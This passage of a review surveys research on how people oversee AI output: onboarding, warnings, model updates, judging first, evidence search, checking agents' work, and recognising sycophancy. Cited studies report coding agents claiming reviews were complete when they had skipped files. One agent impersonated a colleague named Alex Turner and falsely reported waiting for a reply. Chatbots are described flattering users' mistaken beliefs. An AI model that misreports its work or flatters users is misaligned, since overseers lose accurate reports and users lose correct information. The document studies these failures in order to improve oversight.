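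The taught workers were poor at deciding when to use the AI. The answers they took from it scored 50.7, compared with 46.7 for the AI's answers to all the questions, so they did hardly better than if they had used it at random. Even workers with accurate rules managed only 53.4, so people evidently didn't always follow the rules they knew.

### An onboarding algorithm

Half of the workers couldn't put the lessons into words, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues built a system, IntegrAI, that writes the rules for workers (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). In the main task, participants said whether a blurred photo taken from a car contained a traffic light.

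To find out where people needed help, the researchers had 25 people judge photos without the AI and then with it. This showed when people were right, when the AI was right, and when people used its answer.

IntegrAI then converts each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for similar photos. It searches for clusters of photos in which people would do better by following a fixed rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", than by following their current habits. For each cluster it computes

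gain = errors with current habits − errors when following the rule

If people make 30 mistakes on a cluster of 100 photos but would make 18 by always using the AI, the gain is 12. IntegrAI rejects clusters that are very small or very large, or where no single rule suits most of the photos. It adds clusters one at a time, choosing each for its gain over the rules already found.

A language model then describes each cluster in words, using captions of 15 photos from inside the cluster and 5 from outside. IntegrAI tests the description by looking for a photo outside the cluster that fits it well and one inside that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to account for both. For one cluster of empty highways at night, the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, so it also fit a photo captioned as a busy city street at night.

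Trainees started with a fact sheet about the AI's accuracy, which was 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights, for instance, but only 62% on those with one to four. For each of ten clusters, trainees then judged a photo, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and saw the description, the rule and more photos from the cluster. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

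The test had 20 photos, and each condition had 50 participants. Everyone who worked with the AI saw the fact sheet, including the people who got no lessons.

| Condition | Correct | Used the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| People alone | 78.5% | |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| People with AI, examples and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| People with AI, full onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% |

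Full onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no lessons, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The written rules may not have been responsible, though. The group that got only examples and feedback, with clusters from an older method, scored 2.2 points lower than full onboarding, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The training also didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. Before it, people rarely used the AI's answer, although the AI was about as accurate as they were. Afterward they used it more often, so some of the gain may have come from accepting more right answers rather than catching more wrong ones. The overall accuracy and usage figures aren't enough to tell how much came from each.

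### Warnings at the moment of decision

People don't have to remember where a model tends to fail if the software tells them when they need to know. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people, who each sorted 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or bird photos. A third worked alone, a third had a simulated AI, and a third had the AI plus short notes about where it tends to fail. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two groups it handled poorly. The notes appeared only on those 10 items.

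The notes clearly reduced over-reliance in one weak group out of six. The AI tended to confuse two kinds of woodpecker, and people who saw only its answer did worse on these birds than people working alone. Those who also saw the note avoided most of this harm.

When people classified hotel reviews as real or fake, the notes made no significant difference in the groups where the AI was weak. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. With two possible answers, anyone could have scored 80% on these by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. People who saw the notes apparently didn't realize this, so a warning may also need to tell them what to do.

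On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes were more accurate overall than people working alone. But they weren't significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without notes. Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to people relying more on the AI where no note appeared. That was sensible here, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. But in a real job, a reviewer who assumes the AI is right wherever there is no note will miss any weakness the developers didn't know about.

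### Maps of language models

The systems in these experiments each did one narrow task. Mozannar and colleagues also tried their onboarding with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. People using the model scored 75.0% without onboarding and 74.4% after it. One likely reason onboarding didn't help is that people working alone scored only 52.8%, so someone who knows the model is weak on a subject may still be unable to answer the question.

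Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed. They proposed two measures of whether a type of question is worth teaching people about:

coverage = the model's errors on this type ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this type ÷ right answers on this type

A type with high coverage accounts for many of the model's mistakes, and a warning about a type with a high error ratio is usually worth heeding. The researchers applied the measures to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each required. They counted a skill as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the problems requiring that skill wrong.

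| Model | Skills worth teaching | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

The better model's map is simpler but less useful. A reviewer who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of its errors. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them, but reviewers would have more to remember and more of their checks would find nothing. Both models are far behind current ones, which may have different weak spots. The same trade-off still arises for any model whose errors are few and scattered.

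The people in the GPT-3.5 experiment may also have learned from poor descriptions of the model's weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues tested how well IntegrAI could describe GPT-3.5's weak subjects in maths and health. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), its descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what the questions had in common usually worked better, scoring about 4.5 in maths.

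They then taught IntegrAI's original descriptions to 20 people and used a different measure. Before and after the lessons, participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating its failures. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

The average also combines very different results across topics. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Participants only had to decide whether to use the model, so the study didn't test whether they could find the mistake in an answer.

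This matching problem is probably worse in ordinary work. Exam questions come with a subject label, but one page of an AI-written report may contain a calculation, a legal claim and a citation, each of which can go wrong in different ways. Language models can also answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and players of the Marvin game found that sort of boundary hard to learn. Researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), so there is little evidence of how irregular a boundary can be before a map stops helping.

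### When an update moves the errors

Developers often replace language models within months, and a new model can make different mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied such changes with the Marvin game. Players labelled 150 objects, and the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through.

For some players, the new Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. If it had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players earned more than those who kept the old Marvin. For others, the new Marvin failed on objects it used to get right, and they earned less than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin. All the players found out about their mistakes immediately. An overseer without that feedback would probably take longer to adjust.

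When developers train only for accuracy, an updated model often makes errors that the old one didn't. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Starting from so few examples probably exaggerates the problem. Developers can also penalise new errors during training, which improves compatibility but reduces accuracy somewhat.

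Accurate knowledge of where a model fails can become harmful after the model is updated. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients, a group for which the doctor has learned to trust it.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, including 200 under 40 and 200 over 75. The old software makes 50 errors: 40 on patients under 40, none on those over 75, and 10 on the rest. The doctor has time to check 200 predictions and recognises every error among those she checks, so the best plan is to check the patients under 40. The new software makes 20 errors: 2 on patients under 40, 15 on those over 75, and 3 on the rest.

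| Software and plan | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, check under-40s | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New software, check under-40s | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| New software, check 200 at random | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| New software, check over-75s | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The software makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but more of them get past the doctor. Relying on the old map of where the software fails is now slightly worse than having no map. The doctor would notice finding only 2 errors instead of 40, but could easily conclude that the new software needs less checking.

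The compatibility score might not reveal the problem either. If the 15 errors on elderly patients are the only new ones, the new software is still right on 935 of the 950 cases that the old one got right, a score of 98.4%. The score counts every case equally, so it can be nearly perfect even when most of the remaining errors are in cases that nobody checks.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users about changes to a model so that they can adjust their expectations. After an announcement, the doctor would know not to trust the old pattern of errors, but wouldn't know where the errors are now. Random checks would help the doctor find out. A check of 200 randomly chosen patients would find 4 errors on average, about 3 of them concerning people over 75, which is a first clue to the new pattern.

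General lessons about machine learning should stay useful after a model is updated, because they don't depend on one model's weak spots. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. But a general lesson can't direct a reviewer to particular outputs, so it could easily make people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike.

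Reviewers' own weak spots also change more slowly than a model's. A lawyer who can't judge a statistical argument still won't be able to after the model's next update. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, wrote instructions that make a language model give more warnings in fields its user doesn't know well. For an imaginary computing specialist, the model gave warnings on all 30 medical and legal questions but on only 1 of 30 computing questions. For an imaginary literature professor, it gave warnings on only 22 of the 30 medical and legal questions, so the instructions didn't always produce a warning where the user was weak. The test involved no real users, who might have ignored the warnings.

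## Teaching people how to check an answer

Knowledge of a model's weak spots can go out of date with the next update, but a sound way of checking answers should work with any model. Organisations can build such a procedure into their software or teach it to people. For example, software might hide the AI's answer until users have entered their own. This works even on people who are tired or uninterested, but only in that tool. A trained habit should carry over to other tools, if people form it.

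Most of the experiments below imposed a checking step and measured people while it was in place. They can show which steps are worth teaching, but not whether people would keep taking them afterwards.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest defence against anchoring is to form a view before the AI's answer appears. Many workplaces show people the AI's answer first. In Catalonia, prison officials are given a rating from RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely an inmate is to reoffend, and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

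Agudo and colleagues imitated this sequence in an experiment and compared it with the reverse order. They had 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first. All participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

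| Third case, with the AI wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

In the top row, the participants who judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake, so their 66.2% shows only how well people did alone. The bottom row tests whether judging first helps, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right on their own and only 32 were still right after seeing the AI's rating.

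Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's wrong rating, so another 32 must have settled on "medium". Many people seem to have treated the disagreement as a reason to compromise.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer witness statements. People who judged before seeing the AI's answer again gave better initial judgments in the three cases where the AI was wrong. But only 31.3% of them ended up right on all three, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's answer first.

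Other experiments have had better results with the procedure. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen (2019), in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it.

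*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a form of cognitive forcing in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, then choose a similar-tasting dish with less. When the AI was wrong, those who decided first made better choices and followed its advice less often than those who saw the advice straight away, but they still followed some of it.

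Experts may also benefit from learning to check an AI's answers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate even when the AI was wrong. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation. Deferring to an AI that is usually right can be sensible, but it weakens the physician's role as an independent check.

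Judging first also seems to leave people happier with their work. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a hiring experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking before the applicants' details felt less capable and less satisfied with their decisions than people who read the details first.

On balance, it is worth teaching reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but this reveals a disagreement without showing who is right. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having another person settle any disagreement. If no one else is available, a course would have to teach reviewers to recheck the evidence when they disagree with the AI, because a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one is usually wrong too.

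### Telling people to verify

Instructions cost much less than new software. Kupfer and colleagues tested them on 93 people, mostly students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five. The researchers planted errors in each set of ratings, so that the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

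All participants read a description of the dashboard. Some also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Others also read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning about errors increased checking somewhat. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 for those who read only the description. For the second job, warned participants spent 32 seconds on the most detailed material, compared with 15 seconds for the other group. But only 4 of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly between the two groups.

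The extra checking didn't lead to better choices. On average, both groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants. With scores that high, the warning had little room to help, so this was a weak test. In the sample as a whole, people who opened more pages chose better, but that may be because careful people tend to do both.

Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked how thoroughly people had checked, and the warned participants had checked a little more, so it would be too harsh to call their higher ratings false confidence.

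Stressing responsibility made no significant difference to checking or to choices, even though participants reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues mention an earlier flight simulation in which people did verify more when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They suggest that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, which makes it hard to make them feel more responsible. They also cite research in which people performed better when responsible for how they made a decision, but not when responsible for how it turned out. An employer who wants to use accountability should therefore probably ask reviewers to show what they checked, instead of only blaming them when something goes wrong.

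### Searching for evidence

Looking something up is the most obvious way to check an answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people far more time to do this than most jobs would. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 hard questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of the invented language Lojban.

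For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually, but not always, right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a last estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer.

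GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. After about 16 hours of research each, participants without the guiding questions averaged 74%. Those with them averaged 73%, not a significant difference.

When people researched GPT-4's answers, they became more confident in both the right and the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for the wrong answers, so the research had some value, but an effective check should make people less confident in a wrong answer.

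Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often took finding no objection to an answer as proof that it was correct. One participant, whom GPT-4 had convinced of a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt able to give that answer a probability of 100%.

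Finding no objection is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Probability theory gives the rule

new odds = old odds × P(no objection found if the answer is right) ÷ P(no objection found if the answer is wrong)

Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time and that a search never turns up an objection to a right answer. If the search would expose nine in ten wrong answers, finding nothing raises the probability that the answer is right from 75% to 97%. If it would expose only one in ten, finding nothing raises the probability to just 77%. A layperson with 20 minutes to research surgery is probably closer to the second case.

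This suggests that a course could teach reviewers to decide, before searching, what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong. If they can't think of anything, the search won't show whether the answer is right.

GPT-4 was not much help in planning the search. For the 12 answers it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

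Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Some participants wrote that they struggled to understand the legal questions, and people can't recognise an objection they don't understand. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of lacking expertise. Having some participants research the questions before seeing the answer would have helped to distinguish the two.

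### Knowing some answers and accepting the rest

These results seem to conflict with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), an influential paper by Bowman and colleagues. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

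Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and propose a less encouraging explanation: people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. On exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none.

People can score higher than the model without checking its work if they answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person answers those 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, of which 42 are right. That makes 82 correct answers, 12 more than the model gets alone. But if the next model gets all of the person's 40 right, the person adds nothing, and still hasn't learned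 to spot errors in an unfamiliar subject.

The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if people question the model skilfully. But the results from a second set of questions fit the explanation. These questions were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, and the length of the conversation had no significant relationship with accuracy.

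Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 192 people discussed hard two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69% of the time. Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

Experiments on checking should compare people with a reviewer who accepts everything, because an employer who pays for 16 hours of research wants more errors caught than that reviewer would catch.

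### What help to give reviewers

An AI assistant can do some of the research for a reviewer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that how the assistant presents its results makes a large difference. They asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence.

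Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it. The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

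Raters who saw everything did best when the assistant was right, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though the interface had warned them that the verdict might be incorrect. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained less when the assistant was right, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

Raters did clearly worse when a wrong verdict appeared with the assistant's reasoning or its level of confidence. Those who saw only a wrong verdict did slightly worse, but the drop could have been chance. Another group saw two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This did no measurable harm, but it didn't help either, and raters may have ignored the arguments.

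The advantage of showing only evidence may depend on the evidence being honest. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, but an assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations. Quotations that a model had selected to mislead people would be a harder test.

The method works for a company that has to check many sentences. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and raters with quotations judged the rest by majority vote, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

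Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Without help, raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, reduced it. Practice apparently taught raters to do much of what the assistant had done for them. Some of the improvement may also have come from better raters being more likely to return.

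*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), another project led by Jain, tested other kinds of help on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

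Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, using the word more loosely than the DeepMind study, where raters counted as over-relying only if they did worse than unaided people. The model's mistakes didn't clearly harm participants here, but participants also didn't become clearly better at catching them, which is an overseer's job. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

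Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people those where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, but fell by 42 points on difficult science questions. Each of these figures is based on only a handful of questions. The method made no difference to detecting deception. The model had split the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, so none of the smaller questions was about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

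A reviewer using a checklist learned in a course can also answer every item correctly and still miss an error that the checklist doesn't cover.

### Checking the work of agents

Agents are harder to check than chatbots because they may take dozens of steps before they report a result. A mistake in any step can spoil the result, and few people want to read the whole record.

*Looks Fine to Me* includes an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct. Some had a blatant defect and failed the tests supplied with the task. The rest had a silent defect, meaning that it passed those tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could read and edit the code, question the agent, and run the code on inputs of their own.

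According to the summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), they were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would tell good code from bad.

Suppose a function should return the median of a list of numbers, but the supplied tests only use lists with an odd number of entries. Code that fails only on lists of even length will pass those tests. A pass is equally likely with or without this defect, so it shouldn't change the reviewer's confidence that the defect is absent. Entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 to see whether the function returns 2.5 is more useful and takes a few seconds, but the reviewer has to think of trying a list of even length.

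The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, found a similar problem with agents that browse the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

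The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations also suggest that the design mattered. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

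The last study built this list into its new interface, which raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from good results, since participants wrongly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong result rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

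One likely reason is that the list relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Agents' accounts of their own work can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap.

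The full record of an AI's work is usually more informative than the answer alone. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run.

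They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading only those reports would think Alex was slow to answer.

A reviewer with limited time should therefore look at the agent's early decisions and trace the most important claims back to what the agent saw. In the aquarium task, for example, the reviewer would check which web page gave the youth price. This advice is based on where the agents went wrong, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers who follow it catch more errors.

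### From imposed steps to habits

Of these procedures, showing reviewers evidence without a verdict seems the most likely to have improved their judgment, at least until they had more practice. Judging first has produced mixed results. The warning mainly made recruiters put in more effort, while online research and the new agent interface mainly made people more confident.

Little of this work tested whether people can learn a procedure and keep using it. The recruiters' warning was only a few sentences long, and the test followed immediately. The DeepMind raters had practice, but the study did not compare ways of teaching them. The Berlin spacecraft experiments are still the better evidence that people can form a habit of checking, because students who had practised on missed alarms kept looking at the readings when nothing prompted them to.

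A checking habit also has to be quick enough for people to keep up during ordinary work. Several participants in the agent studies wanted a faster way to verify results because they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Few people will spend 20 minutes researching every claim, but writing down a rough answer and one sign that the AI is wrong might take a minute.

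In a proper test, one group of reviewers would learn that short procedure while a second group spent the same time reviewing AI output without the lesson. A few weeks later, both groups would review a mix of right and wrong answers in an unfamiliar tool that didn't remind them of the procedure. If the trained reviewers caught more errors without rejecting more right answers, the habit would have carried over. Some untrained reviewers would use a version of the tool that enforced the procedure, to show how much accuracy people lose when they have to remember it themselves.

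## Learning to recognise sycophancy

Most ways of checking an answer begin when something looks wrong or when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. A sycophantic error causes neither, because the model is repeating a mistaken belief the reviewer already holds.

Sycophancy can lead reviewers to accept wrong answers that match their beliefs and doubt right answers that contradict them. On questions where this happens often, a reviewer's d′, the signal detection measure of how well they distinguish wrong answers from right ones, can fall below zero. This means they reject right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

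Reviewers can reasonably guard against anchoring by making their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, but this doesn't protect them from sycophancy if they then tell the model what they decided. The model's agreement is evidence that they are right only if it would have disagreed with a wrong judgment. Similarly, finding no objection to an answer is evidence for it only if the search would have found one had the answer been wrong.

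Agreement from a sycophantic model is weaker evidence that a reviewer is right than agreement from a model that isn't sycophantic, but both look like a second opinion to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is right 60% of the time. If a model agrees with 90% of the reviewer's right judgments and 20% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that the reviewer is right from 60% to 87%. If a sycophantic model agrees with 95% of the right judgments and 80% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 64%.

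Sycophancy is harder still to recognise in personal advice, because there is usually no correct answer to compare the advice with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on AI advice about conflicts with others. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair the conflict, yet people trusted them more and rated them as better. The replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Every sentence in such a reply may be defensible, so the reader has to notice that the other person's side has been left out.

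### A chatbot that agreed with beginners

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot endorses people's misconceptions. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two badly performing prediction models, each with four planted errors. Each student worked on one model with a chatbot instructed to endorse the student's beliefs, and on the other with a chatbot that lacked this instruction and usually corrected misconceptions. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per model.

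On average, students closed 49% of the gap between the broken model and a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% could easily be due to chance. Students' mistaken beliefs about the models weakened after they used the corrective chatbot but not after they used the sycophantic one. They asked both chatbots a similar number of misguided questions and relied on both about equally often.

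In interviews afterwards, only 7 of the 24 students described a difference related to agreeableness. Five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

Some students had noticed worse answers but blamed their own prompts. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. A course that teaches that good prompts produce good output would encourage this explanation.

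Attachment to a belief can lead students to trust a chatbot when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a misconception, got irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said. Another student was sure that a model was not overfitting (learning its training data too closely). The corrective chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored it and later rated it as less reliable for disagreeing.

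The 49% probably overstates how well an ordinary chatbot would have done, because a separate AI model that had the list of planted errors identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. Nobody had told the students that one chatbot might flatter them, and they could have done better than 7 in 24 if they had known.

The students wrote down their own hypotheses before chatting, and the researchers encouraged them to open the chat with those. In pilot tests, people who only asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their beliefs, and the two chatbots then behaved similarly. Forming a hypothesis first is still good practice, but the reviewer should keep it out of the prompt.

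### Warning people about flattery

If people don't notice sycophancy, the easiest remedy is to tell them about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

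One group saw no label. A second saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the last two groups differed from the group that saw no label.

| Measure | Sycophancy label | Label that also mentioned harm |
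|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

*\* Statistically significant*

The labels made people think somewhat less of the chatbot, but had no significant effect on what they thought of themselves or what they meant to do about the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people perceive sycophantic AI without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

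The results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much as they lowered perceived objectivity, although only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect on this belief reach −0.19 and −0.20, so they don't rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had decided beforehand would be large enough to matter. The evidence against a useful effect on repairing the conflict is stronger, at least for the longer label.

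Political discussions have produced a similar result. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

One possible reason is that people find sycophancy harder to see in their own conversations than in someone else's. An outsider who doesn't share the user's opinion may notice that the chatbot offered praise instead of reasons, while the user can see the same reply as a correct assessment of a good idea.

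A general warning wouldn't remove that difference, because someone can accept that chatbots flatter people and still think this particular compliment was deserved. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the third-person effect, in which people believe a bias affects others but not themselves. They also point out that the labels didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and sycophancy may work partly through those feelings.

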